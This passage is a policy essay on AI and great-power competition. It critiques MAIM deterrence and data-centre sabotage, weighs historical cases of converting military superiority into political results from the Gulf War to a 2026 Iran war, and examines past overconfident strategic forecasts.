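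### Objections to the theory

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) resembles nuclear deterrence less than its name suggests. Under mutual assured destruction, a government retaliates when its rival uses nuclear weapons, and neither side loses anything by waiting because it can still retaliate later. Under MAIM, a government acts against a rival's development of AI and may lose the ability to do so if it waits too long, which creates the same pressure to move early as in preventive war. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* rejects threats of preventive war as a way to control AI and relies instead on mutual restraint, assurance and resilience.

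A state also has to know what its rival is doing. Hendrycks and colleagues say that one unknown flaw in an iPhone or in office chat software would be enough to spy on most AI companies. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, accepts that China has the skill to follow American work closely and that American companies probably cannot keep it out. But it raises the possibility that Chinese officials will not believe the evidence they see, because influential people in China are more likely than those in the United States to doubt that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence. Deterrence would then fail, because China would not feel threatened until it was too late. CNAS likewise finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for the Chinese government but is not yet the main goal of the country's AI researchers.

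Red lines are even harder to set, because AI development has no clear threshold like the arrival of missiles in Cuba. Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about fully autonomous AI research, as distinct from research that AI only assists. At OpenAI, the share of short research tasks that agents completed without help doubled between March and October 2026, and it is hard to identify the point at which a red line would have called for China to sabotage the company. A rival that attacks early looks like the aggressor, but if it waits for certainty, a superior AI may already be defending the target. CNAS warns that the emergence of AGI may not be a distinct or observable event.

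The theory is also unclear about which advantages should provoke an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish a "strategic monopoly", which would cancel a rival's nuclear deterrent, from "subnuclear dominance", in which one state has overwhelming cyberweapons or drones but its rival can still retaliate with nuclear missiles. China would strongly dislike American subnuclear dominance. But to prevent it by sabotaging American companies, China would have to attack more or less continuously, because ordinary progress in AI also leads to that kind of dominance.

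Secrecy also conflicts with deterrence. Training runs are unpredictable, which Hendrycks and colleagues see as useful cover for an attacker, who can degrade a model without causing a diplomatic crisis. But a company that blames its own engineers for the failure will not learn that it has crossed a line, and will train the model again. Hidden sabotage can delay a project, but to deter one the attacker has to let the victim recognise the sabotage, which risks retaliation.

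Physical attack also has limits. Hendrycks and colleagues show convincingly that burying a giant data centre is impractical, since it would take three to five times as long to build and cost hundreds of billions of dollars. But a company does not have to bury anything if it can spread its chips over many ordinary sites, and by 2025 OpenAI had already trained GPT-4.5 across several data centres. It can also keep copies of its models elsewhere. Growth in computing would also shorten the effect of an attack. If a country's AI computing doubles every nine months, a country that lost half of its chips and kept building at the planned rate would be back to its old total in about five months. Destroying half of American AI computing would be an act of war on an enormous scale, and it would gain China roughly as much time as it now lags behind.

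Iran's attacks on the Amazon sites prove that a middling power with drones can put large data centres out of action. They are weaker evidence about MAIM, because Iran was already at war with the United States and the buildings were within easy reach and served banks and shops. The attacks don't show whether China would fire on data centres in Virginia or Texas during peacetime, which American nuclear weapons might deter it from doing.

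Still, the weakest form of the theory survives these objections. China and the United States both know that they can spy on each other's companies and could sabotage some of their work, so a government planning a secret dash to superintelligence has to allow for interference. But a stable stalemate would need confidence that interference would be timely, successful and peaceful, and the theory does not justify that confidence.

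The main practical disagreement is over whether to protect data centres. Burdette and Demelash recommend making preventive attacks harder with "dispersed, hardened, and redundant" data centres, so that AI development does not depend on a few vulnerable places. Frelinger and Mueller also give priority to resilience, arguing that the United States should prepare to avoid disaster whichever way the race goes instead of trying to win it or slow it down. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to agree not to fortify, because a protected project frightens the other side. Protection reduces the danger of an attack but makes an unchecked bid for superintelligence easier, so the choice depends on which danger is greater.

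In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) models the race as a series of games and finds that conditions for cooperation can appear once the players take into account shared dangers, such as misuse or loss of control, and how those dangers accumulate. Each government would have to believe that the other fears the technology as much as it fears losing. Meanwhile, companies are spreading out their data centres anyway, because no single place has enough electricity.

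## Turning military superiority into political results

A country that won a large lead in AI despite copying, embargoes and sabotage would still have to convert it. Conversion means turning a capability, such as better weapons or better AI, into the political result its owner wants, and how hard this is depends on what the owner wants. To win a battle, an army only has to destroy or drive off the forces in front of it. Compelling an opponent is harder, because the opponent has to decide to give in, and it can refuse for as long as it prefers more punishment to the winner's demands. Building a lasting order is usually hardest, because large numbers of people who never fought have to go on behaving as the winner wishes for years, ideally after its soldiers have gone home.

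After 1991 the United States was extremely good at winning battles, but its record at compelling other governments to do what it wanted and building lasting political orders is mixed. People who expect a great deal from military AI mostly cite the battlefield victories.

### The Gulf War as evidence

Aschenbrenner's comparison between a lead in AI and the 1991 war over Kuwait depends on how lopsided that war was. By his account, Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, at least matched the coalition in numbers, and had had ample time to dig in. Attackers would normally need to outnumber such defenders by three or five to one. The coalition crushed Iraq's army in a 100-hour ground war, losing 292 dead and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 dead and over 3,000 tanks. He credits the coalition's guided bombs, early stealth, tank sights and reconnaissance.

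His figures for losses are about right. In *Victory Misunderstood*, Biddle (1996) counted 240 attackers killed out of 795,000, fewer than one in 3,000. The higher figure of 292 seems to include accidents. Iraq's tank losses are plausible too. By Biddle's figures, bombing destroyed roughly 1,850 tanks, and a single American corps then destroyed as many as 1,350 more. Estimates of Iraqi deaths vary widely, and some are well below 20,000.

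The comparison of numbers is wrong, however. Biddle found that the coalition clearly outnumbered the Iraqis in the theatre as a whole. The 100-hour figure also leaves out the six weeks of bombing that came first. The example still largely holds, because in several of the main battles the Iraqis had at least as many troops as their attackers and still lost. The more serious dispute is over why they lost so badly.

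### Technology and Iraqi mistakes

The closest published forecast of coalition deaths in the 1991 Gulf War was three times too high, and most were more than ten times too high. Even the Israelis in 1967, in one of the most lopsided victories of the century, lost soldiers at over ten times the coalition's rate. Biddle wanted to explain why the coalition's losses were so low.

Better weapons alone do not explain the one-sided American victory over Iraq in 1991. The Marines mostly used tanks from the 1960s, without the thermal sights or modern armour of the army's M1A1s, yet they lost fewer tanks than the army did. In training exercises in the Mojave Desert, American soldiers playing the enemy with simulated Soviet-made T-72 tanks almost always beat units with M1A1s. Poor Iraqi morale does not explain the victory either. Conscripts at the border surrendered in large numbers, but the Republican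 Guard, Iraq's best troops, fought back and even counterattacked.

Biddle argued that the new weapons let skilled troops punish mistakes far more severely than before. The Guard hid its tanks behind loose heaps of sand, which were visible from thousands of metres away on the flat desert and did not stop American shells. It also failed to get warning of the attack from its forward posts. That would have hurt any army, but it hurt the Guard more because weeks of bombing had taught Iraqi crews to leave their tanks and run for shelter when they heard explosions, and many were in the shelters when the American tanks arrived.

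He tested this on the battle of 73 Easting. On 26 February 1991, three American cavalry troops attacked through a sandstorm and wiped out a Republican Guard brigade. The Iraqis lost 113 armoured vehicles and destroyed one American vehicle. Researchers had reconstructed the battle in a detailed computer simulation, so they could change one condition at a time and rerun it.

| Iraqi mistakes | American technology | American vehicles lost, out of 68 |
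|---|---|---|
| Exposed positions and no warning, as in the real battle | Thermal sights and control of the air | 2 |
| No warning | Thermal sights and control of the air | 5 |
| Exposed positions | Thermal sights and control of the air | About 2 |
| Neither mistake | Thermal sights and control of the air | Almost 50 |
| Exposed positions | Control of the air only | 39 |
| Exposed positions and no warning | Control of the air only | 16 |
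| Exposed positions and no warning | Neither | 40 |

When the simulated Americans had all their technology, they lost almost nothing if the Iraqis made at least one of the two mistakes, but most of their force if the Iraqis made neither. American skill also mattered. When the attackers arrived strung out, as a poorly trained unit would, they lost more than 25 vehicles even though they had better equipment and the Iraqis made both mistakes. Biddle concluded that technology widens the gap between skilled and unskilled armies but changes little between armies of equal skill.

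The simulation covers a single desert battle. *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"* (1997) explains that it also assumes the Iraqis fought as well as Americans apart from the two mistakes. The figure of almost 50 therefore applies to an army with American skill and Iraqi tanks. An Iraqi army that had only learned to dig proper defensive positions would have done much worse.

Four analysts published replies. Thomas Keaney gave more of the credit to air power, while Thomas Mahnken and Barry Watts gave more to "situation awareness", a commander's knowledge of where everyone is. Daryl Press argued that better technology and better soldiers were each enough to produce a rout. To show that skill was enough, he cited the Burqan oil field, where Marines with older weapons beat off an Iraqi attack without loss. He made the case for technology with Wadi al-Batin, where Iraqi tanks fired on M1s at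 very short range and still lost. Press's *The Myth of Air Power in the Persian Gulf War* (2001) called air power "neither sufficient nor necessary" and credited the training and equipment of the American and British ground troops.

Biddle answered that the Marines at Burqan were defending, which is easier than attacking prepared positions. The Iraqi defenders at Wadi al-Batin showed little skill, with at least 76 tanks scoring between four and eleven hits at point-blank range, but they still knocked out four M1s. He also complained that Press had replaced the hard question of why losses were the lowest on record with the easier question of why the war was one-sided.

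For anyone asking whether a technological lead is decisive, though, the easier question may be the right one, since Israel's 1967 victory was decisive at ten times the coalition's loss rate. Aschenbrenner could accept what Press says about Wadi al-Batin, but he would then have to accept what Press says about Burqan too, and therefore that better soldiers would have routed the Iraqis without a 20-year lead. On either account the war is a poor test of technology, because the coalition had both better weapons and better soldiers.

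### The lesson Washington drew

American commanders drew a simpler lesson, presenting the Gulf War as having revealed the future of war, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *A Less than Splendid Little War*. Defence thinkers expected precise air and missile strikes to dominate future wars, and the contest for information to matter more than armoured breakthroughs. They called this change a "revolution in military affairs". In July 1996 the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, John Shalikashvili, made much of this thinking official in *Joint Vision 2010*, which promised that better information and precision would give American forces "full spectrum dominance", meaning superiority in every kind of operation.

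The American armed forces came to rely much more on guided weapons, which made up about 8 percent of the bombs and missiles their aircraft used in 1991 and about two-thirds in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Biddle had warned in 1996 that the new weapons would help most against unskilled armies, where the United States was already strongest, and that cutting soldiers' training to pay for them would be a mistake. His warning was about battles, where the new weapons did very well.

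### Afghanistan and Iraq

In October 2001 the United States sent a few hundred special forces soldiers and intelligence officers to Afghanistan, where they directed bombers for local militias opposed to the Taliban. The Taliban lost Kabul in five weeks and their last stronghold, Kandahar, in two months. About a dozen Americans had died in the country by the end of the year. The invasion of Iraq was larger, but American troops took Baghdad in three weeks. When President Bush announced the end of major combat on 1 May 2003, about 140 Americans had died.

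The table lists these victories and what followed them. The Afghan totals come mainly from the US inspector general for Afghan reconstruction, the Iraqi costs from the Congressional Research Service, and the Iraqi civilian deaths from the Iraq Body Count project.

| | Afghanistan | Iraq |
|---|---|---|
| Fall of the capital | 13 November 2001, after five weeks | 9 April 2003, after three weeks |
| Departure of American troops | August 2021 | December 2011, with a return in 2014 |
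| American military deaths | About 2,450 | About 4,500 by 2011 |
| Local deaths | At least 66,000 soldiers and police and 48,000 civilians | More than 100,000 civilians by 2011 |
| Cost to the United States | About $840 billion for the war and $145 billion for reconstruction | About $815 billion by 2014 |
| Outcome | The Taliban returned to power | An elected but weak government, with strong Iranian influence |

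These costs leave out interest on the money borrowed and the long-term care of veterans. Researchers at Brown University, who include the interest, estimate that the Afghan war cost about $2.3 trillion.

Iraq was a partial failure. Saddam Hussein did not return, and Iraqis have voted in several national elections since 2005. But Iraq did not become the stable ally American leaders had wanted. In June 2014 the jihadist group Islamic State captured Mosul, Iraq's second-largest city, as much of the American-trained army there fled.

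More firepower would probably not have changed the result. The political scientist Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, says that a lack of military capacity was not what stopped the United States from imposing its preferred form of government in either country. Part of the trouble was that the war mattered less to Americans than to the people they were fighting, such as the Taliban, who had nowhere else to go. In December 2009, President Obama announced in a single speech that he would send 30,000 more troops to Afghanistan and that they would start to leave in July 2011, so the Taliban knew roughly how long they had to wait.

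American officials also knew little about the countries they were running. In 2006 a bipartisan commission, the Iraq Study Group, found that only six of the 1,000 people at the American embassy in Baghdad spoke fluent Arabic. In May 2003 the occupation authority had dissolved the Iraqi army, putting several hundred thousand men with military training out of work. Many of them joined the insurgency, and precision weapons were of little use against insurgents whom American soldiers couldn't tell from civilians.

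America's opponents also stopped fighting in ways that left them exposed to American weapons. Insurgents in Iraq used roadside bombs instead of tanks and fixed positions, and the bombs caused about half of American combat deaths there. Congress gave a new Pentagon agency more than $18 billion to find ways to counter them, but the bombers kept changing their designs. The Taliban rested and recruited across the border in Pakistan, a formal American ally.

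The best period of the Iraq war came when the Americans changed their methods too. In 2007 they sent about 30,000 more troops and paid Sunni tribesmen, some of whom had recently fought the Americans, to fight al-Qaeda. Violence fell steeply, but the Iraqi government then did little to keep the tribesmen on its side, and the gains did not last.

### Where superiority did convert

Kuwait is the clearest success. Lacquement (2020), in *The Gulf War 30 Years Later*, notes that the United States met its objectives quickly and at fairly limited cost. It was trying to restore a government that had been in power seven months earlier and that Kuwaitis wanted back. An article in War on the Rocks also stresses the diplomacy. The Soviet Union cooperated, China was eager to end its isolation after the killings around Tiananmen Square, and a wide range of Arab states joined the coalition. President George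 H. W. Bush stopped short of Baghdad, so he never had to decide who should govern Iraq.

The coalition also made a harder demand, that Iraq give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes under international inspection. Iraq destroyed most of its stocks in 1991 but kept poor records and obstructed the inspectors for years, so the United States couldn't tell that force had largely achieved its purpose. American aircraft patrolled the country throughout this period and bombed it in December 1998. The United States led an invasion in 2003, after which American search teams found no stockpiles.

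The war in Bosnia, which killed about 100,000 people, ended in 1995. NATO bombed Bosnian Serb forces for about three weeks from 30 August, while Croatian and Bosnian government troops drove them back on the ground. The Dayton agreement followed in November and left the Serbs with their own republic on 49 percent of the territory, a loss they could accept. Bosnia remains divided and badly governed, but the fighting has not resumed in thirty-one years.

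The result in Kosovo is harder to judge. NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days in 1999 without losing anyone in combat. The bombing did not protect the Kosovo Albanians it was meant to help, since Yugoslav forces drove out more than 800,000 of them during the campaign. President Slobodan Milošević withdrew his forces in June, after Russia joined in pressing him to do so and NATO dropped an earlier demand that its troops be able to move freely throughout Yugoslavia. Most of the refugees returned within months, but several thousand NATO soldiers are still in Kosovo.

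In Bosnia and Kosovo, the United States demanded concessions its opponent could survive. It also had help from fighters on the ground, and it and its allies sent large numbers of troops afterwards. Bosnia got about 60,000, or about one for every 60 people, and Kosovo got roughly one for every 40. Iraq had about one foreign soldier for every 150 people in 2003, and Afghanistan had fewer than one for every 1,000 in 2002. To match the ratio in Bosnia, the coalition would have needed more than 400,000 soldiers in Iraq. Before the invasion, the army's chief of staff, Eric Shinseki, told Congress that it would take several hundred thousand, but civilian officials at the Pentagon dismissed his estimate.

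### A war with AI in it

The war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026 is the first large American war in which AI helped to choose targets throughout. The American military used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that gathers intelligence and suggests what to strike. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month, and that the strikes on the first day killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. *The Iran War's Hard Lessons* (Boot, 2026) adds that the strikes carried little risk to American service members.

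President Trump had given several aims for the war with Iran, from destroying its ballistic missile forces to making sure that it could never have a nuclear weapon (Sullivan 2026, *Has Trump achieved his goals in the war with Iran?*). The preliminary deal of June evidently settled little. In July, Shuker and Milburn (2026) judged in *Outgunned, But Not Outplayed* that Iran was "dictating the terms of the peace". By late November, according to O'Connor, Khamenei's son was in charge, Iran was still attacking American forces and the few tankers that sailed, and the Strait of Hormuz was effectively under blockade. Trump acknowledged that the war had probably contributed to his party's losses in the November elections.

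Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". This fairly describes what happened, but it tells us little about more advanced AI. Maven made an air campaign faster, but nobody used it to assess whether an air campaign could reopen a strait or bring about a friendlier government. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* raises a more immediate problem, that analysts working at that pace have to know when to question the machine's recommendations.

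### From AGI to power

In *Superpowers and AGI*, his August 2026 report for CNAS, Jacob Stokes writes that building AGI "would not automatically convert to geopolitical dominance". A country with AGI would need to find valuable tasks that AGI could do more cheaply than the alternatives, and sometimes there might be none. He names five ways AGI could shift power between the United States and China: faster economic growth, influence over the world's information, new military capabilities, loss of control over the AI, and effects on domestic politics.

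Growth is the most promising of these, though the bottlenecks that slow AI research could also slow growth, and cheap copies would let other countries share in it. Governments can limit foreign influence over information by blocking foreign services, as China does. Weisiger doubts that any message, however well made, could persuade soldiers or citizens to act against their core interests. People who suspected they were reading a foreign machine's propaganda might become more nationalistic, which would make a conquered country harder to govern.

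New weapons provoke countermeasures. Both sides in Ukraine have answered drones with jamming and simple netting, and a weapon that gives one side a large advantage becomes the other side's first target. Weisiger also points out that even a perfect strategist has to gamble. Germany's conquest of France in 1940 depended on French and British generals failing to notice the main attack in time. A superhuman planner might have found the same plan, but its success would still have depended on the generals' mistake.

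The remaining mechanisms can take power away from the country that builds AGI. A government that lost control of its AI could suffer the earliest and most severe harm. Mass unemployment could turn voters against the government that won the race to AGI, and CNAS recommends preparing programmes to cushion the shock.

### Spreading a technology and inventing it

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, makes the best-developed historical argument that the country that invents a technology need not gain the most from it. *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) examines why one country pulled ahead economically in each of three industrial revolutions. Ding thinks it was usually the country that spread a general-purpose technology, one with uses almost everywhere, through the largest part of its economy. The standard explanation is that the leading country dominated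 the newest and fastest-growing industry.

Around 1900, Germany led the world in chemicals and made most of the world's synthetic dyes. But it was the United States that overtook Britain as the leading economy, largely by spreading machine tools and standardised parts through one industry after another. Americans were not the best scientists of the time, but their colleges trained many ordinary mechanical engineers. In the 1980s Japan took much of the market for memory chips and consumer electronics, and many Americans expected it to become the leading economy. But the United States was better at using computers outside the computer industry, partly because its universities had expanded computer science, and Japan never caught up.

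If AI follows the same course, the model gap matters less than how many hospitals, factories and army depots use AI well. Researchers at CSET, a Georgetown University centre, note that industrialisation remade national power over decades and in waves. The writer Sebastian Mallaby, on the Council on Foreign Relations' podcast *The AI Trilemma* (2026), thinks the race may depend on which country puts AI to work across its economy. Ding has found that China does much better on measures of innovation than of diffusion, which would favour the United States. But the Chinese government is trying to fix this. Ruby Scanlon, a researcher quoted in CNAS's *Sharper* (2026), describes it as "really pushing this diffusion agenda".

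Ding draws on only three cases, and in all of them people had to learn to use the new machines, which is why he emphasizes training. An AI that can do a job on its own might spread with much less training of workers. A report for RAND describes how the leader could then gain a "decisive economic advantage". The leader's AI would earn money as firms deployed it, the money would pay for better AI, and followers would fall further behind with each cycle. This would link invention to diffusion, but it would still depend on deployment, as Ding says. His theory explains who leads the world economy after several decades. It does not cover a sudden military breakthrough, and believers in a decisive advantage expect the contest to be decided long before then.

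### If AI removed the limits

Someone who expects superintelligence could accept the record of the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq and still think it irrelevant. The United States failed there because it had too few soldiers, knew too little about either country, and tired of the casualties and expense. AI might supply soldiers who don't die, officials who speak every dialect, and planners who notice within days that a policy is creating enemies. Technology has overcome such limits before. Malaria kept most Europeans out of the African interior until the nineteenth century. An OpenAI paper on international security cites historian Daniel Headrick's account of how steamships and quinine extended European military reach. By 1914, European states ruled nearly all of Africa.

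The argument is strongest on labour. If robots could do a garrison's work, putting 400,000 of them in Iraq would be a question of money. No soldier would die when one was blown up, so voters might tolerate an occupation for decades. The argument is also fairly strong on knowledge. The United States took four years to find its bargain with the Sunni tribes, and an AI that understood each sheikh's interests might have proposed it in the first summer. Offering people something they want seems much more likely to persuade them than using clever messages to distract them from their interests.

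But American leaders wanted an Afghan government that could survive without them. Robots could have held Kabul in 2021 and for many years after, and the government might still have been no better able to stand alone. A state willing to rule other people permanently by force would have an easier task. China has shown in Xinjiang, with cameras, checkpoints and the detention of perhaps a million Uyghurs, how far a sufficiently brutal government can suppress resistance with existing technology. So AI would probably be more useful for conquest than for the kind of order the United States said it was building. Even conquest might not last, since European empires ruled most of Africa in 1914 and most of it was independent again within about sixty years.

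The other side would have AI too. In Biddle's simulation, American losses rose from 2 vehicles to almost 50 when the defence was better, and an army could at least learn from a cheap open-weight model to dig in its tanks and post lookouts. But its soldiers would still have to practise, and an army like Saddam Hussein's might ignore the advice. Against a country with poor forces and no nuclear weapons, then, a large lead in AI could well remove much of what stopped the United States after 2001.

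China is a different case, and the one most AI strategists have in mind. Aschenbrenner wants its government to accept a nonproliferation regime, which means compelling it to give something up and then verifying, year after year, that it has. Iraq in the 1990s had hardly any allies and no nuclear weapons, and American aircraft flew over it almost daily, yet Washington still could not tell that it had disarmed. Inspectors would find a large data centre more easily than a store of nerve gas, but copies of a trained model, which fit on a few disks, would be much harder to find.

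## Why leading states misjudge their position

American officials expected a quick and orderly handover in Iraq after Baghdad fell. Calling them overconfident in hindsight explains little if people use the word only for policies that failed. A general who gives a plan a 70 percent chance of success and then loses may have judged the odds correctly. Overconfidence here means that people are right less often than their stated confidence implies. One can measure it by pooling many judgements. For a single forecast, one can check whether the outcome fell within the range the forecaster thought possible.

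The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman asked 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from NATO countries and their partners to estimate the chances that various statements were true, such as that NATO's members outspend the rest of the world on defence. His study, *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), pooled more than 60,000 of these judgements. When the officials put the chance at 90 percent, the statement was true only 57 percent of the time.

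A common way to score such answers is to square the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50 percent scores 0.25. The officials' 90 percent answers scored 0.57 × 0.1² + 0.43 × 0.9², or about 0.35, so they would have scored better by answering 50 percent to each of those questions.

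These were quick answers to a survey, and studies of real intelligence work have had more mixed results. Friedman cites an analysis of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence officers, which found that the officers were underconfident. Another study, of 199 American judgements about the spread of nuclear weapons, found that analysts were badly overconfident at first but improved over time.

### How long the atomic monopoly would last

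In 1945 only the United States had the atomic bomb, and its government badly wanted to know when the Soviet Union would get one. The question was simpler than most forecasts about AI because it concerned one country and a device that Americans had already built. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after Hiroshima and sooner than almost everyone had expected.

General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, had a low opinion of Soviet engineers and industry. Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* reports that within three months he gave three different estimates of how long the Soviets would need to build a bomb, the longest of them 15 to 20 years. The physicists Leo Szilard, Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, who had met Soviet colleagues or read their work, expected a Soviet bomb in about 1951. President Truman thought the Soviets would never build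 one, according to War on the Rocks.

| Date of forecast | Forecaster | Expected date of the first Soviet bomb |
|---|---|---|
| September 1945 | Groves | 1952 to 1955, at a peacetime pace |
| October 1945 | Groves | 1950 to 1965 |
| October 1945 | Szilard | About 1951 |
| November 1945 | Groves | 1960 to 1965, if the Soviets worked in complete secrecy |
| 1946 | Bethe and Seitz | About 1951 |
| October 1946 | CIA analysts | 1950 to 1953 |
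| December 1947 | CIA analysts | Probably not before 1953, almost certainly not before 1951 |
| July 1948 | CIA analysts | Mid-1953 most likely, mid-1950 at the earliest |

All these forecasts overestimated how long the Soviet Union would take to build a bomb, and even the widest ranges left out 1949. The CIA's 1948 estimate, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, gave mid-1950 as the earliest date "remotely possible". The Soviet test came about ten months before that. The analysts repeated the estimate five days before the test and again on 20 September, three weeks after it, according to the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington that publishes declassified documents. Truman announced the test on 23 September.

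*How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury 2005) shows that the agency's projections of the first Soviet atomic bomb became "more precise but less accurate" between 1946 and 1949. Analysts judged Soviet progress against the American project, although the Soviets had spies inside that project, German scientists, and the great advantage of knowing that a bomb would work. They also trusted prewar geological surveys of Soviet uranium. The United States and Britain had bought nearly all the high-grade ore known elsewhere and restricted exports of ore-processing equipment, and the analysts assumed that these measures were working.

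The analysts had evidence to the contrary. In early 1947 a source at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, reported that the plant was making 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, while the whole United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. The only use for that much calcium of that purity was extracting uranium metal, and it was enough for about 60 tons of uranium a month. The analysts saw that this implied large reactors, but they decided that the Soviets could not have the ore to fuel them, when the Soviets were already mining uranium in the Urals.

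Gordin noticed that people with more access to secrets tended to give longer estimates of how long the Soviets would take to build an atomic bomb. Groves knew how hard the industrial work had been and how little uranium the Soviets seemed to have. He was right that these were the main obstacles, but he did not foresee how much Stalin would make an impoverished country sacrifice to overcome them. The physicists' estimates were closer partly by luck, because they thought mostly about the physics, which was the easier part.

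Forecasters also meant different things by "having the bomb". Some meant a first test, while others meant a stockpile or aircraft able to reach American cities. They could therefore agree on "five years" without agreeing on what would happen by then, and some were still saying five years in 1948. Senator Arthur Vandenberg did better than most, correctly writing in April 1946 that the secret would probably last no more than five years.

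### Preventing a new rival

In February 1992, two months after the Soviet Union dissolved, Pentagon officials under Defence Secretary Dick Cheney circulated a secret draft of the Defense Planning Guidance, which sets priorities for the armed forces. According to extracts printed in MERIP's *One World, No Rivals* (1992), their "first objective" was to prevent another rival as threatening as the Soviet Union from emerging. Someone leaked the draft to the New York Times, and Senator Joseph Biden called it "literally a Pax Americana".

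The officials then softened the wording, replacing "rival" with "hostile power" and "preeminent responsibility" with "leadership" (National Security Archive, *Prevent the Reemergence of a New Rival*, 2008). Cheney published the result in January 1993. Hal Brands, who studied the declassified papers for *Choosing Primacy* (2018), found that the substance had hardly changed and that it matched what the first President Bush and his advisers already believed. Clinton's campaign had criticised the draft, but his administration kept most of the strategy.

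The strategy's ambition did not by itself make it overconfident, but the strategy relied on a forecast that enough American strength would discourage other countries from competing at all. The 1992 draft Defense Planning Guidance did not take this for granted, and stated that the United States would have to look after the interests of other rich countries well enough that they saw no reason to challenge it.

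Ten years later George W. Bush's advisers were more certain. The White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2002) promised forces strong enough to dissuade adversaries from building up their militaries to match American power. Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, said in The Globalist's *U.S. National Security* (2002) that with sufficient strength "you can dissuade military competition".

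Japan and Germany did not compete with the United States, but they had been American allies for decades and might never have tried. China did compete, and its military spending rose every year. One can't prove that a weaker United States would have faced a smaller or larger Chinese build-up, but Rice's claim was much too simple. The Department of Defense's *National Defense Strategy of the United States of America* (2005) soon took a different view and warned that opponents would "seek to offset our advantages".

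Brands defends the original choice as reasonable and thinks several of its premises held up well over twenty-five years. He has a good case for 1992. No rival on the Soviet scale appeared for at least two decades, and the officials who wrote the draft did not want to fight everywhere. Bush had just stopped short of Baghdad and had stayed out of the war in Yugoslavia. But the same strategy became much riskier once leaders assumed it would work almost automatically.

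### Trade and freedom in China

The United States gave China permanent normal trade terms in 2000 and supported its entry into the World Trade Organization the next year. In *The Inevitable Rivalry* (2021), John Mearsheimer attacks this policy, which officials called engagement, and doubts that any other state in recent times has made a strategic mistake as bad. He says American leaders believed that trade would turn China into a peaceful democracy, so they helped a future rival grow rich. He thinks Washington should have kept tariffs high and limited technology exports while China still depended on American markets. In his view, China would still have risen, but later and to a weaker position.

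Three successive American presidents expected trade and technology to make China freer. George H. W. Bush said that economic incentives made democracy "inexorable", and George W. Bush promised that trade with China would "promote freedom". In March 2000 Bill Clinton joked that China's attempt to control the internet was like trying to nail Jell-O to the wall. China has since built the world's most elaborate system of internet censorship.

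The political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston argues in *The Failures of the 'Failure of Engagement' with China* (2019) that critics have misdescribed the policy of engagement. He quotes officials who were much more cautious than those critics suggest. Secretary of State Madeleine Albright said in 1997 that political progress would be gradual at best and was "by no means inevitable". Samuel Berger, Clinton's national security adviser, said that commercial diplomacy was not an adequate human rights policy. George W. Bush, as a candidate in 1999, said there were "no guarantees". According to Johnston, these officials expected Chinese society to become more open, which it did to some extent. He says they did not expect the Communist Party to give up power without a struggle, and that democracy was never their main aim.

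Johnston tests engagement with China against the hopes Clinton set out for it in 1997 and finds that China became more supportive of international rules in five of six areas, including trade and arms control, but not in human rights. WITA's *Matters of Record*, drawing on public sources from the Clinton years, also reports that the policy had real successes. A 2019 column in *The Japan Times* sides with the critics of engagement, under the heading that every president since Reagan had been wrong about China.

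Mearsheimer's answer to the point about hedging is that officials who admitted China might not become democratic still assumed that an undemocratic China would be weak. The 2002 strategy supports him. In it, Bush's advisers called freedom, democracy and free enterprise the "single sustainable model for national success". They wrote that China's pursuit of advanced weapons was "an outdated path" that would hamper its own greatness, and that "in time" China would find that social and political freedom is the only source of that greatness. They did not allow for a country becoming rich, powerful and more repressive at once, as China has.

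Johnston is right that few officials were sure China would become a democracy, but officials were far too sure about what would happen if it did not. Forecasters can give each event sensible odds and still fail to consider the combination that occurs.

Mearsheimer's alternative might not have worked. RAND's *Shaping China's Ambitions* (2022) argues that the United States never had the option of stifling China's rise. Johnston adds that an isolated China might have armed itself faster and helped North Korea and Iran get nuclear weapons. Mearsheimer's estimate of how far American pressure could have slowed China is also a forecast that nobody can check.

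### The opposite mistake

American leaders have also been much too pessimistic. Soon after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, American intelligence agencies projected that the Soviets could have as many as 500 intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. John F. Kennedy made this "missile gap" an issue in the 1960 presidential election. By September 1961, after satellites had photographed much of the Soviet Union, the agencies had cut their estimate to 10 to 25 launchers. The true number was four, and the United States had dozens. Although it was already ahead, the United States went on to build 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

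In the late 1980s many Americans thought their country was in decline. Paul Kennedy's *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987), which popularised the idea of imperial overstretch, was a best-seller. In 1988 Bill Clinton said, "We don't dominate as we once did." Five years later his national security adviser, Anthony Lake, described the United States as the dominant power of the age. The country had changed much less than these judgments of it, but the Soviet Union had gone. The American share of world output is about the same now as in the mid-1990s.

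Japan frightened people most. It had large trade surpluses and was buying American companies, and a saying of the time was that the Cold War was over and Japan and Germany had won. Japanese share prices peaked at the end of 1989 and the economy then stagnated for years, but the fear persisted. Militarist Monitor's *1992 Draft Defense Planning Guidance* quotes Krauthammer, who defended the Pentagon draft in 1992 by asking what the alternative was and answering "Japanese carriers patrolling the Strait of Malacca". He was describing a world without American primacy, so he could say that events never tested his claim. Still, the same people could be very confident about American power while fearing a rival that was no longer gaining.

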